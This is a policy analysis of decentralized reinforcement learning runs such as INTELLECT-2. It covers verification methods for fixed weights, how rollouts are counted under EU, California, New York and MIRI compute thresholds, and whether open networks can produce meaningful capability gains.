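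A complete reinforcement learning run differs physically from serving because the trainer uses the workers' answers to update the weights, then sends the new weights back to the workers. An inspector therefore has to watch long enough to see the weights change, and should ideally observe both the workers and the trainer.

A rule could avoid the problem by counting all the work behind a trainer's rollouts as training, wherever it took place. Inspectors would then start with the trainer's records. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025), which proposes chips that report securely on their own use, suggests such chips could verify how much reinforcement learning a developer has done. But a count based only on the rollouts used to update the model could be far too low, as it would have been in the run by Gill and colleagues. The records would also need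 to include discarded rollouts, which the developer would have a reason to leave out.

### Could a provider prove that its weights stayed fixed?

A provider that wants to show it is only serving customers could try to prove that its machines ran the same weights for a long time. This would be strong evidence against reinforcement learning because rollouts go stale. At 22 minutes per round, a month contains nearly 2,000 rounds. If a worker's weights did not change during that month, its rollouts would be too old for an INTELLECT-2-style trainer after the first few.

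One method uses a secure enclave, a part of a computer designed to keep even the owner from reading or altering it. *Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations* (2026) describes a system in which the enclave hashes the weights at startup and attaches the hash to a signed record of every later answer. Changing even one weight changes the hash completely, so small updates are as visible as large ones. The hash also covers the adapter, so a new adapter would show up even if the base model stayed the same. The verifier still has to trust that the enclave kept the weights unchanged after startup and that the owner hasn't broken into the hardware.

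In INTELLECT-2, Jaghouar and colleagues had every worker compute a hash of each new set of weights and compare that hash with the trainer's, so that no worker generated rollouts from a damaged download. A secure log of those hashes would have shown a new hash in every round, whereas a log from a machine serving one fixed model would contain the same hash throughout.

Another method is for a verifier to repeat some of the work. The provider records its prompts, answers and random seeds, and the verifier reruns a random sample on the declared model. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (Rinberg, Karvonen et al., 2025) uses shared-seed checks to catch a hacked server that hides stolen weights in its answers. For one model with 30 billion weights, the checks cut the data an attacker could hide to less than 0.5% of what would otherwise be possible. The same checks could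 show that answers came from the declared weights. They would probably miss the change from a single training step, but should work better as training moves the policy further from the declared model.

For open-weight models, outsiders can make a limited check without the provider's help. Karvonen and colleagues sent questions to several companies that run Llama 3.1 8B, asked for the most probable token each time, and compared the answers with those from their own copy. A mismatch doesn't prove that a company has trained the model further, because different software or rounding could also cause it. In a test of companies that run Kimi K2, some matched a reference version's use of tools only 61–72% of the time. The check also covers only machines that answer public requests, which a machine producing rollouts doesn't have to do.

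This is the main difficulty with proving anything about a whole data center. A provider can show that particular answers came from a fixed model, but it also has to show that its other chips weren't doing something else. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* proposes comparing the total verified work with what the chips could have done. If a provider with 1,000 GPUs accounts for 95% of their time, the equivalent of 50 GPUs remains unexplained. That is far fewer than the 512 that INTELLECT-3 used, but more than enough for the small runs on grail.

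MIRI's *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification* describes a way to close this gap. Devices on the network cables would record what enters and leaves a group of chips, and isolated computers would repeat a random sample of the work. The design is meant to distinguish inference from training and confirm that the chips ran only approved models. If it worked as intended, a series of new weights would be hard to miss, even if each update were small.

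None of this is ready for routine use. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* estimates that inspectors could monitor weight changes in a chip's memory within about three years, but says it is unclear how this would work or how reliable it would be. *Beyond Training* (2026) reviews 20 ways to govern inference and concludes that verification is the bottleneck in every scenario it considers. Even perfect proof that a model's weights are fixed would not rule out the model generating training data for another one.

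## Whether training-compute thresholds catch reinforcement learning on open-weight models

A training-compute threshold is a number of FLOP above which a law or proposed treaty places duties or bans on a model. INTELLECT-2's reinforcement learning probably took at most about 1% as much compute as pretraining its base model, and an addition that small will rarely push a model over a threshold. Counting the discarded rollouts makes the run's compute several times larger, but even then, of the rules discussed here, only one limit in a proposed treaty might apply to it.

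### Three ways to count

A threshold can apply to a single training run, to all the compute used for a model and its ancestors, or only to the compute a later developer adds. Suppose a company spends 80 units of compute pretraining a model, and someone else then does three reinforcement learning runs of 10 units each. The largest single run is 80 units, the cumulative total is 110, and the later runs total 30. The model exceeds a 100-unit threshold only if the rule uses the cumulative total. The modifications exceed a 25-unit threshold only if the rule adds the three later runs together.

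Each of these counts might include only the weight updates, the updates plus the generation of the rollouts that the trainer used, or the updates plus the generation of every rollout.

### The total for a run like INTELLECT-2

Take a model with 33 billion weights and 900 rounds of training, each with 4,096 rollouts averaging 6,000 tokens. (INTELLECT-2 had time for at most about 960 rounds.)

4,096 × 6,000 × 900 ≈ 22 billion tokens

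Generating these tokens takes 2 FLOP per weight and training on them takes 6:

generation: 2 × 33 billion × 22 billion ≈ 1.5 × 10²¹ FLOP

weight updates: 6 × 33 billion × 22 billion ≈ 4.4 × 10²¹ FLOP

The total is about 5.8 × 10²¹ FLOP if the trainer uses every rollout. It is 2.4 × 10²² FLOP if generation took 4.5 times as many FLOP as training, the ratio reported for INTELLECT-2. This second total is probably too high because the ratio may include unused capacity. However, the trainer likely makes two extra passes over each rollout, which would raise the two totals to about 8.8 × 10²¹ and 4.0 × 10²² FLOP.

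QwQ-32B, the starting model, was built on Qwen2.5-32B. If Qwen2.5-32B was trained on all 18 trillion tokens in the Qwen2.5 dataset, its pretraining took about 6 × 33 billion × 18 trillion, or 3.6 × 10²⁴ FLOP. The table leaves out the extra passes and Alibaba's reinforcement learning on QwQ-32B.

| What counts | This run alone | With pretraining |
|---|---|---|
| Weight updates | 4.4 × 10²¹ | 3.568 × 10²⁴ |
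| Also the rollouts used | 5.8 × 10²¹ | 3.570 × 10²⁴ |
| Also discarded rollouts, at the reported ratio | 2.4 × 10²² | 3.588 × 10²⁴ |

The treatment of rollouts changes the run's own total about fivefold and the cumulative total by about half a percent.

### The European Union

The EU's AI Act requires all providers of general-purpose models to document the model, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data, though open-source developers are exempt from some of the documentation. Providers of models with "systemic risk" must also evaluate the model, report serious incidents and protect it against theft. The Act presumes systemic risk if training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) add two tests, which are not legally binding but show how the Commission intends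 to enforce the Act. One treats a model that generates language as general-purpose if its training took more than 10²³ FLOP. The other makes someone who modifies a model its new provider if the modification took more than a third of the original training compute.

For an ordinary general-purpose model, the European Commission counts only compute "directly contributing to parameter updates", which seems to leave out rollout generation. But to decide whether a model has systemic risk, a provider must add up all the compute that contributed to the model's capabilities, including the compute used to train any weights it started from.

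This cumulative count includes discarded data. If a developer generates 100 samples and trains on the best 10, all 100 count, because the developer needed them to find the 10. Groups of rollouts that the trainer filters out closely match this example. The guidelines exempt failed data-generation experiments only where the benefit is what humans learn from them.

A more useful exemption for open networks covers synthetic data that is publicly accessible. Compute spent generating such data doesn't count, and the guidelines don't restrict who generates it. A network that published all its rollouts might therefore be able to exclude all the compute used to generate them.

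How rollouts are counted makes little difference in the example, because the base model's training compute is already well above 10²³ FLOP and the total stays well below 10²⁵ even if every rollout is counted. The European Commission also accepts estimates within 30% of the true figure, and the whole reinforcement learning run is far smaller than the error this allows in the pretraining estimate.

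The run is even further below the one-third limit. A third of the original model's 3.6 × 10²⁴ FLOP is 1.2 × 10²⁴ FLOP, about 270 times the compute the run used for weight updates and 50 times its total compute including discarded rollouts. If a modifier can't find out or estimate the original compute, the limit becomes 3.3 × 10²² FLOP for an ordinary model or 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP for one with systemic risk, a third of the relevant threshold in each case. The Commission acknowledges that few modifications may currently be large enough to reach the limit, and expects the rule to matter more in future.

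The two EU counts also seem to leave a gap. Suppose one company releases a model trained with 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP and another adds 2 × 10²⁴ FLOP of reinforcement learning. The total is 1.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP, above the systemic-risk threshold. But the modification used only 22% as much compute as the original training, so the second company would not normally become a provider, and the first company isn't responsible for what the second did.

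The one-third rule is only an indication of whether a modification has significantly changed a model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The Commission may also designate a model as having systemic risk because of its capabilities or impact, without relying on a FLOP count. Designation is the most promising EU tool for dealing with a small training run that produces a large gain, but it works only after someone has noticed the gain.

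### California and New York

California's SB 53 applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. Its text in the AGORA database of AI laws (*California SB 53*, 2025) is clearer about reinforcement learning than the EU guidelines are, because the total includes the original training run and any later "fine-tuning, reinforcement learning, or other material modifications". Integer operations also count, so rounding a worker's weights doesn't exclude its operations from the total.

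Discarded rollouts probably count, since generating them is part of the computing for reinforcement learning, but the definition doesn't mention them. The law is also unclear about someone who modifies another company's model. The total includes the original run, which suggests that the original developer's computing counts toward the modifier's total. But a "frontier developer" is a person who "has used, or intends to use" that much computing power, which suggests that only the modifier's own computing counts. On the second reading, a small group could further train an open-weight model that was already above 10²⁶ without taking on any duties.

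The 10²⁶ threshold is about 28 times the example's cumulative total, so the question doesn't arise there. Even above the threshold, the heaviest duties, such as publishing a safety framework, apply only to developers with over $500 million in annual revenue, and a network of volunteers might have none. A smaller developer would have to publish a basic transparency report and report critical safety incidents.

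California's legislature acknowledged in SB 53's opening findings that models that come from smaller companies or are behind the frontier may pose catastrophic risks in the future and require more legislation. From 2027, a state department must recommend each year whether to update the law's definitions, and must consider whether people other than the developer could verify who is covered.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, a law firm's summary. The original version also required a training cost above $100 million, but MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* says the final one adopts California's definition of covered models. The example should therefore fall outside the RAISE Act too.

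One version of SB 1047, an earlier California bill that the governor vetoed in 2024, covered any model made by fine-tuning a covered model with more than a set amount of compute, according to a State Assembly committee analysis. This separate threshold would have avoided the question of whether the original model's training compute counts toward the modifier's total. It would have applied to models fine-tuned from QwQ-32B only if QwQ-32B was itself covered.

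### MIRI's limit on post-training

The treaty drafted by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) has much lower limits. According to Ruiloba Portilla, it would ban training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP, require monitoring and prior approval for those above 10²², and separately ban post-training above 10²³.

The first limit would forbid anyone from pretraining another model like Qwen2.5-32B, but that model's weights are already public. The third is meant for cases like this one, in which someone keeps improving an existing model, but the example run uses only about a quarter of the compute needed to reach it. Counting discarded rollouts could change the outcome only for the monitoring limit, because they could raise the run's total from below 10²² to more than twice that figure. This assumes that the limit also applies to post-training runs.

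A limit on single runs also gives developers a reason to divide their work. Five runs of 2.4 × 10²² FLOP total 1.2 × 10²³, which is above the post-training limit, though each run is well below it. To prevent this, a rule would have to add up successive runs on the same weights, and inspectors would need to know that the runs were connected.

| Rule | Threshold in FLOP | What it counts | Do discarded rollouts count? | The example |
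|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU, general-purpose model | 10²³ | Weight updates | Apparently not | Base model already over |
| EU, systemic risk | 10²⁵ | Cumulative total | Yes, unless public | Under |
| EU, modifier becomes provider | One-third of original | Modification alone | Only if the original has systemic risk | Under |
| California and New York | 10²⁶ | Cumulative total | Probably | Under |
| MIRI, monitoring | 10²² | Training run | Unclear | Over only if they count |
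| MIRI, post-training ban | 10²³ | Post-training run | Unclear | Under |

The method of estimating FLOP can matter more than any of these details. The European Commission allows developers to estimate training compute by multiplying the number of chips, the training time, the peak speed of each chip and the share of that speed actually used. INTELLECT-3 used 512 H200s for two months. At 989 trillion operations per second per chip and the 50% utilization assumed in the Commission's examples, this gives about 1.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, 13 times MIRI's post-training limit.

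The Commission also allows developers to estimate compute by counting tokens. If INTELLECT-3's rollouts averaged 20,000 tokens and its 25-minute steps filled the whole two months, the total would be about 2.7 × 10²² FLOP, a quarter of the limit. This assumes 8 FLOP per token for each of the model's 12 billion active weights. Discarded rollouts and the extra computation for long texts would raise the total, but probably not by a factor of 50. Most of the difference comes from time the chips spent waiting for memory or for each other. A regulator who assumed normal pretraining utilization would therefore greatly overestimate the compute used in a reinforcement learning run.

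### Who is responsible when nobody owns the network

In an open network, thousands of people might own the machines, and each might have supplied only a tiny part of the total compute. The European Commission considers a similar case, in which different individuals or organizations develop a model for a collaborative or consortium. The provider is usually the coordinator but may be the consortium itself, and the Commission would decide case by case. A site that only hosts the model for download is not the provider.

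On this basis, Prime Intellect would fairly clearly be responsible for the whole INTELLECT-2 run, including rollouts from volunteers' machines, because it chose the tasks, updated the weights and released the model. California's law should lead to the same result because it covers a person who has "trained, or initiated the training of," a model, and volunteers who only generate rollouts do neither.

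The answer is less clear for a SAPO-style swarm, in which each participant updates its own model and is therefore a separate modifier with a very small compute total. If every participant counted the rollouts it received, the same computation would be counted several times. If the swarm broadcast its rollouts publicly, the EU exemption might remove them from every participant's total. A network like Agora, in which peers train one model without a leader, would produce a single model with no obvious owner. Whoever starts such a run and sets its rules seems the most natural person to hold responsible, at least until the network can run without them.

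The rules may also be hard to enforce against the person responsible. The EU duties apply to foreign companies that put a model on the EU market, but an anonymous group that posts weights online has no office to inspect and perhaps no assets to pay a fine.

### The case that thresholds miss the gains

R1-Zero's large gain in mathematics came from reinforcement learning that took less than 4% as much compute as pretraining. The model's total training compute was almost the same before and after the reinforcement learning, so a threshold based on that total would barely distinguish the two versions.

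Ruiloba Portilla cites an estimate that, on three mathematics and science tests, an ordinary model would have needed about 10 times as much training compute to match a reasoning model of similar scale. If reinforcement learning gave Qwen2.5-32B the same gain, it would perform on those tests like a model trained with 3.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP, which is above the EU's threshold for systemic risk. Its official total would still be about 3.6 × 10²⁴ FLOP, which is below the threshold.

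In a report published by GovAI (the Centre for the Governance of AI) in October 2025, Ord argues that inference causes two different problems for training-compute thresholds. One arises when a model uses more inference compute per answer after its release, and the other when developers use inference during training.

Training-compute thresholds don't count the compute a model uses for inference after release. An earlier version of the essay, Forethought's *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025), gives a rule of thumb that multiplying inference compute by 10 has about the same effect as multiplying pretraining compute by 5 (10 to the power 0.7). By this rule, a model trained with 10²⁴ FLOP and given 10,000 times as much inference compute would perform like one trained with nearly 10²⁷ FLOP. Reinforcement learning makes such gains easier to achieve because it teaches a model to use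 long reasoning well.

In February 2025, Forethought presented this as a threat to the whole approach of governing AI by training compute. By October, Ord had moved to the milder view that longer thinking complicates thresholds but doesn't necessarily require abandoning them. Models trained with more compute also benefit from thinking longer, and the gains eventually level off.

The data support the milder view. Ruiloba Portilla found that scores leveled off as models used more tokens, in every release period examined, and that models with more training compute scored higher for any given number of tokens. Ruiloba Portilla estimates that a model trained with a tenth of the compute needs about 25 times as much inference to reach the same score, although the post's example, 1.6 million tokens against 111,300, is a factor of only 14. A small model can therefore match a somewhat larger one by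 using more tokens, but it probably can't make up for a thousandfold difference in training compute.

Inference during training is closer to what rollout workers do. Ord describes a loop in which a model uses extra compute to produce better answers, learns to produce answers of that quality directly, and repeats this many times. DeepMind used such a loop to train AlphaGo Zero to play the board game Go. The final network was rated 3,055 without search, roughly the level of a human professional, and 5,185 with it. Pluralis's run on Macs had a similar effect on a small scale, since the trained model needed far fewer attempts to succeed.

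In Ord's view, the EU Act counts this inference as training compute, but oversight begins only when a company places the model on the EU market. A company could make its best model much more capable without outsiders knowing. The European Commission narrows this gap somewhat. A provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model will cross the threshold, even if training hasn't finished, and some internal uses count as placing a model on the market. But a laboratory that kept a model only for its own research might still have no duties.

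It is uncertain how far such a loop can improve language models. Ord had not seen laboratories use one successfully for this, and pointed to Grok 4, for which xAI spent about 10²⁶ FLOP on post-training with apparently little improvement. Ord considers that evidence inconclusive. Together, Grok 4 and R1-Zero suggest that the compute spent on reinforcement learning is a poor predictor of how much a model improves. If so, a low threshold would catch some unimportant runs and miss some important ones.

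### Replies to this argument

One reply is that the base model's training compute has already been counted. Qwen2.5-32B's estimated total is above the EU's 10²³ FLOP test, and a base model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP would bring stricter duties for its developer. The developer should then assess what others could do with the weights, including by further training. This is a good reason to set thresholds low enough to cover strong open-weight models before their release. Counting the base model doesn't help with models that came out before the rules applied or whose totals are below the threshold. It also creates no duties for the person who does the reinforcement learning, who could use up to 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP on a model trained with 10²⁵ FLOP, enough for nearly 140 runs like the example, without reaching the one-third mark.

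Another reply is that small runs add little. INTELLECT-2 barely improved on its starting model, and the large gains on grail and on Pluralis's Macs were in smaller models and on narrow tasks. A developer who starts from a plain base model can gain much more, but often only catches up with a reasoning model that anyone can already download. So far, the open-network runs that the thresholds didn't cover don't seem to have produced a model that regulators would have wanted to stop. This argument would no longer hold if a small run took a public model well beyond the best ones available.

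Cumulative rules prevent a developer from avoiding a threshold by moving a large part of training into a later stage. California's total explicitly includes reinforcement learning, and the EU's includes discarded data. But a run can count toward the total and still leave the model below the threshold. QwQ-32B would need about 270 runs like the example to reach 10²⁵ FLOP, which would take more than ten years if each took two weeks and they ran one after another.

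Ord mentions a rule that would cover any model with more than 10²⁶ FLOP of pretraining, and any with more than, say, 10²⁴ FLOP that has also been post-trained to use long reasoning. QwQ-32B and INTELLECT-2 would both qualify. This threshold would be less clear, because inspectors would have to decide what kind of post-training counts. Ord also suggests relying more on capability tests, which the EU Act allows and California's current law does not.

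The last reply is that the location of the machines doesn't matter, because the same run in one data center would use the same FLOP and fall under the same thresholds. Distillation can use even less compute. Suppose a teacher with 66 billion active weights generates a million solutions of 10,000 tokens each, and a student with 33 billion weights trains on them once. Generating the solutions takes about 1.3 × 10²¹ FLOP and training the student takes 2.0 × 10²¹. The total is 3.3 × 10²¹, a little over half of the example's lower figure. The European Commission doesn't require the student's developer to count the compute used to train the teacher, or the compute used to generate the solutions if those solutions are public.

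This reply seems right about the thresholds, which would also miss a small, effective run on a company's own servers. Scattering the rollout workers makes it harder to find the run and to check how many rollouts it discarded, but even a complete and accurate count of the compute for a run of this size would be below every threshold in force.

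## Whether capability gains can now be produced outside large data centers

A run like INTELLECT-2 stays below every legal threshold in force, but this matters only if such a run can make a model much more capable. The argument that it can goes like this:

1. Reinforcement learning accounts for a growing share of the gains in AI capability.
2. Scattered machines can write its rollouts.
3. Someone can gather enough of these machines and pay for them.
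4. Strong open-weight base models stay available.
5. Therefore, people can produce important capability gains outside large data centers.

### Two early versions of the argument

When Prime Intellect launched INTELLECT-2 in April 2025, Jaghouar and colleagues wrote that decentralized training suits reasoning models even better than it suits pretraining, and that reasoning models gave decentralized training its first chance to reach state-of-the-art performance. They also expected open projects to have an advantage over companies, because a large community can write tasks and grading programs together. With enough contributors, they wrote, "open-source AI can outpace the closed labs".

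The same launch led Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, to question an assumption behind much AI policy, that only a few organizations can gather enough compute to train powerful systems. In *Import AI 409*, an issue of a newsletter on AI research, he argued that decentralized training could add "loose federations of organizations pooling compute" to that group. He made this conditional on models like INTELLECT-2 being good and generating economic value, but INTELLECT-2 turned out hardly better than its starting model.

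Clark's forecast about size was more accurate. Clark predicted a decentralized training run of 70 to 100 billion parameters by December 2025. That month, Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) reported that an open network called Templar was pretraining a model with 72 billion parameters.

### Where recent gains came from

Pretraining loss measures how badly a base model predicts text it has not seen. It is the average negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to each correct token. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) reports OpenAI's losses back to GPT-3.5, measured on the company's own code. GPT-3.5's loss was about 0.99, which corresponds to a typical probability of 37% for the correct token. A later model that produced groundbreaking results in mathematics had a loss of about 0.76, or a probability of 47%.

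The loss describes only the base model, so any gain that doesn't show up in it must come from later training or from longer thinking. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Anthropic's reply to Pachocki, compares losses with scores on an index of general capability:

| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
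| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

From GPT-4o to o3, the score rose by 22 points while the loss hardly changed. GPT-4.5 had a clearly better base model than o3 but scored 12 points lower.

This supports the first premise for 2023 to 2025. According to Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026), OpenAI's progress in those years came almost entirely from post-training, but pretraining began to improve again with GPT-5.3. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra and Denain (2026) calculate that pretraining loss fell by about 0.022 a year until early 2026 and by 0.156 a year afterward, seven times as fast. So reinforcement learning's share of OpenAI's gains may now be shrinking. The philosopher Toby Ord suspects that the shape of the loss curve is partly a measurement artifact.

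The share may also have jumped once instead of growing steadily. In late 2026, the blogger nostalgebraist argued in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* that OpenAI's rate of progress roughly doubled in 2024, when it introduced reasoning models, and that Anthropic's did the same in late 2025. If so, each company got a single speedup from reinforcement learning.

The best estimate for open-weight models is that about half of their progress didn't depend on better base models. In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, Ivanov studied 19 reasoning models released between January 2025 and July 2026. Among models with equally good bases, capability scores rose by 6.9 points a year, compared with 13.3 for the best open-weight models overall. Ivanov puts the share at 52%, with a range of 35–75%. This includes gains from distillation and better training examples, so the share due to reinforcement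 learning alone must be smaller. The result was similar whether Ivanov measured loss on code or on web text, which partly answers the objection that OpenAI used only code.

Pachocki would object to giving reinforcement learning so much credit, and writes in the same post that other methods mostly harness intelligence that comes from pretraining. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, similarly says that pretraining gives a model knowledge and later training lets it use that knowledge. This seems right, but it only slightly weakens the argument for decentralized training, because anyone who downloads an open-weight model gets the pretraining for free.

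### How leading companies divide their compute

The share of compute used for reinforcement learning has risen, though the public evidence is patchy. DeepSeek used less than 4% as much compute for R1-Zero's reinforcement learning as for pretraining. In July 2025, a chart from xAI suggested that Grok 4 had used about equal amounts for the two stages. In *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?* (November 2025), Ord guessed that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had not quite reached equal amounts but were probably close.

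The evidence from 2026 is less direct. In a November talk, *Pushing Frontiers in Open Language Model Post-Training*, Lambert (2026) compares post-training to pretraining at the start of 2023, because post-training is quickly becoming too resource-intensive for most groups. On the other hand, 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026) quotes Anthropic's Sam McCandlish as saying that most Claude models released in 2026 took less than 10²⁶ FLOP to train, many far less. If that covers every stage of training, Anthropic used less reinforcement learning compute on these models than the roughly 10²⁶ FLOP that xAI used for Grok 4's post-training.

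### Ord's estimate of what further gains cost

Ord compares two charts that OpenAI published with o1. One shows the effect of letting the model think for longer. Using 100 times as much inference raised its score on AIME from about 20% to 80%. The other shows the effect of more reinforcement learning, where a hundredfold increase raised the score only from about 33% to 66%. Each tenfold increase in training therefore helped about half as much as a tenfold increase in inference, so going from 20% to 80% would take 10,000 times as much training. A later chart of o1's and o3's training fits this, with a 10,000-fold increase raising the score from about 26% to 88%. For equal gains, then:

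increase in reinforcement learning compute = (increase in inference compute)²

By this rule, ten times as much reinforcement learning is worth about as much as letting the model think three times as long.

Companies could afford tenfold increases in reinforcement learning compute while it was a small part of training. In Ord's example, raising it from 1% of pretraining compute to 10% increases total training compute by only about 9%. Once reinforcement learning uses as much compute as pretraining, another tenfold increase makes the total 5.5 times as large. Ord expected perhaps one or two more jumps in reasoning ability before these increases became too expensive. A gain as large as that from GPT-3 to GPT-4 would take about a million times as much reinforcement learning compute.

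The rule also applies to contributions from small groups. Suppose a company has spent 10²³ FLOP on a model's reinforcement learning, and volunteers add 2.4 × 10²² FLOP, the higher estimate for a run like INTELLECT-2. This 24% increase would improve the model's performance about as much as letting it think 11% longer.

Ord's evidence comes mainly from one company's charts of one mathematics test, and the million-fold figure multiplies two rough ratios. The small gains from added compute may also be partly due to rollouts getting longer during training. If rollout length grows in proportion to the number of updates, total compute grows with the square of that number, so 100 times the compute allows only 10 times as many updates. That would halve the gain from each tenfold increase in compute, and developers could avoid some of this loss by limiting rollout length.

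Another objection is that reinforcement learning may raise the level at which longer thinking stops helping, in which case no amount of inference with the old model would replace the training. People also dispute whether the extra inference is too expensive to continue, as the title of Redwood Research's *Most recent progress probably isn't from unsustainable inference scaling* suggests. One test is to compare the growth in cost per task with the growth in the length of tasks models take on.

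I find the estimate more useful as a description of 2024 and 2025 than as a forecast.

### Curves that level off

Khatri and colleagues studied the same question with controlled experiments that took more than 400,000 GPU-hours. They found that a model's success rate on held-out problems follows an S-shaped curve:

share of the possible gain achieved = 1 / (1 + (M / C)^B)

C is the compute spent so far, M is the compute at which the model has made half of its possible gain, and B sets how steep the curve is. With B = 1, the model reaches 50% of that gain at M, 91% at ten times M, and 99% at a hundred times M.

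The team's best recipe, ScaleRL, followed such a curve closely. They trained a model with 8 billion weights for 100,000 GPU-hours, and a curve fitted to the first half of the run predicted the second half well. This shape helps small groups because they can get most of the available gain early. Interconnects' *How to scale RL* notes that a model often makes about 80% of its improvement in the first few steps.

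But adding volunteers doesn't raise the performance ceiling. In one test, using more precise numbers in the model's final layer raised it from 52% to 61%. A larger mixture-of-experts model surpassed the 8-billion-parameter one with a sixth of the reinforcement learning compute. So a group with many small machines could easily get worse results than one with fewer machines that can hold a bigger model.

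Each of these curves describes a fixed model and a fixed set of problems, and a success rate can't go above 100%, so the curves don't show that reinforcement learning as a whole is reaching its limit. Harder problems would produce a new curve, if someone could supply them.

### Gathering the machines and paying for them

The second premise is the best supported. Cursor generated Composer 2's rollouts in several regions, and smaller runs have relied on volunteers or consumer Macs. Khatri and colleagues got their best results when they let the trainer run up to eight updates ahead of the rollout workers, so even a strong recipe can tolerate some delay. The main limit is that each machine, or closely linked group of machines, must hold the whole policy.

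Whether anyone can gather enough machines depends on the size of the run. Epoch AI estimates that the compute used in decentralized training runs has grown about 20-fold a year since 2020, compared with 5-fold for leading models. The largest decentralized pretraining runs still used about 1,000 times less compute than Grok 4's training. Templar, the largest active network Epoch AI found, performed about 9 × 10¹⁷ FLOP per second, 300 times less than a leading data center could.

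Epoch AI sees room for decentralized training networks to grow by a factor of 30 to 3,000, but doesn't expect them to reach the frontier this decade. The upper figure is based on the roughly $30 billion of hardware and infrastructure behind Bitcoin, and the lower one on Folding@home, a project in which volunteers' computers simulated proteins. The lower figure looks too high, because Folding@home's peak of 2.43 × 10¹⁸ FLOP per second was only 2.7 times Templar's speed. Comparing the size of a possible 100-day training run with the largest decentralized runs so far does give a factor of about 30.

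These figures are mostly about pretraining, and reinforcement learning on an existing model can need far less compute. At Templar's speed, the 2.4 × 10²² FLOP of a run like INTELLECT-2 would take about seven hours. Chips do arithmetic much more slowly when generating text, but even at a tenth of the speed the run would take three days. Matching Grok 4's post-training would take about three and a half years at full speed. An open network could therefore already supply enough compute for a modest run, but not for one on the scale of the leading companies' runs.

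A decentralized training run can use many machines that belong to few contributors. Epoch AI reports that INTELLECT-2 used over 800 nodes, while Clark counted 18 contributors early in the run. If both figures are representative, the average contributor supplied more than 40 machines, which seems more typical of a small hosting business than of a person with a gaming computer.

A start-up could afford a large reinforcement learning run, though it would be expensive for a hobbyist. ScaleRL's run took 100,000 GPU-hours, which would cost $290,000 at the $2.90 an hour that Song and colleagues assume for an H100, and more on the newer GPUs it used. Judging by Pluralis's run, in which 14 Macs did about the work of one H100, replacing the GPUs that generated ScaleRL's rollouts would take roughly a thousand Macs for 100 days.

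Someone with that much money would probably find it easier to rent a cluster. Scattered machines would matter more if cloud providers refused the customer, if a government restricted large rentals, or if people donated computing time. Epoch AI argues that, by watching data centers, regulators can control only models that are too large for decentralized projects to train.

### How good the open-weight models are

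Nobody can withdraw weights that thousands of people have downloaded, so models already released will stay available. New releases depend on a few companies, the strongest of which are mostly Chinese, and any of these companies could stop releasing weights.

In late 2026, the best open-weight models were some months behind the leading closed ones, and the gap seems to be widening. Ivanov's trend for open-weight reasoning models is 13.3 points a year (range 11.6 to 14.9), while Epoch AI's trend for the frontier is 16.6. At those rates, the gap grows each year by 3.3 points, or about two and a half months of frontier progress.

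The gap is even larger for an open network, because the strongest open-weight models, such as MiniMax M4, don't fit on volunteers' machines. The fourth premise therefore holds for a company that can rent a few large servers, but only in a weaker form for people using their own computers.

Reinforcement learning could make up some of this difference. Ivanov's figure of 6.9 points a year, with base model quality held fixed, equals about five months of frontier progress. But well-funded companies produced those gains, and the leading companies keep improving their models while a small group catches up.

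### Large companies can use the same methods

The techniques that make reinforcement learning easier to distribute also help the largest companies. They can generate rollouts in several data centers, use older chips no longer good for pretraining, and send only the weights that changed. Epoch AI estimates that the largest data centers each have the computing power of about 300,000 H100s. It doubts that leading companies will use machines over the open internet, since they can afford more efficient ones of their own.

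This is a strong objection to the hope that open-source AI will outpace the closed labs, but a weaker one to the idea that decentralized training creates risks. A model that can break into a hospital's computers is just as dangerous even if a company has a better one, although the company's model might help the hospital defend itself.

The leading companies might also agree to common limits, which Pachocki proposes basing partly on pretraining loss. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) reports Anthropic's concern that this would encourage companies to get more out of reinforcement learning instead. A limit on loss also would not constrain a group that trains an open-weight model further, since its base model stays the same.

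### Tasks, graders and skilled staff

Training may be limited less by the supply of rollouts than by the supply of suitably difficult problems and programs to grade the answers. Interconnects reports that 8-billion-parameter models can already solve most of the mathematics problems in open training sets after simple training on worked examples, and warns that a lack of harder data may soon hold back open projects that use stronger models. Realistic agent tasks are harder to build because each one needs a working environment as well as a grader.

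Capability gains also depend on skill. The performance ceiling in Khatri and colleagues' experiments varied with details that are easy to miss, such as the precision of one layer. According to Interconnects, most of the important ideas are public, but open labs often lack the resources to combine them in the right way. Lambert's more recent warning about post-training suggests that doing so has become harder.

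Prime Intellect's answer is to have the community write the tasks. This is plausible for mathematics and programming, where thousands of people can each contribute a few problems. It does less to solve the shortage of skilled staff, but AI may help with that, since an AI agent has already reproduced an asynchronous training method in ten days. If agents also become good at building tasks and graders, compute would again become the main limit.

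### Reaching the frontier or teaching one skill

No open network described here can catch up with the leading models in general capability. To do so, a group would need a better base model than those available, many kinds of tasks, and far more compute than volunteers have supplied so far.

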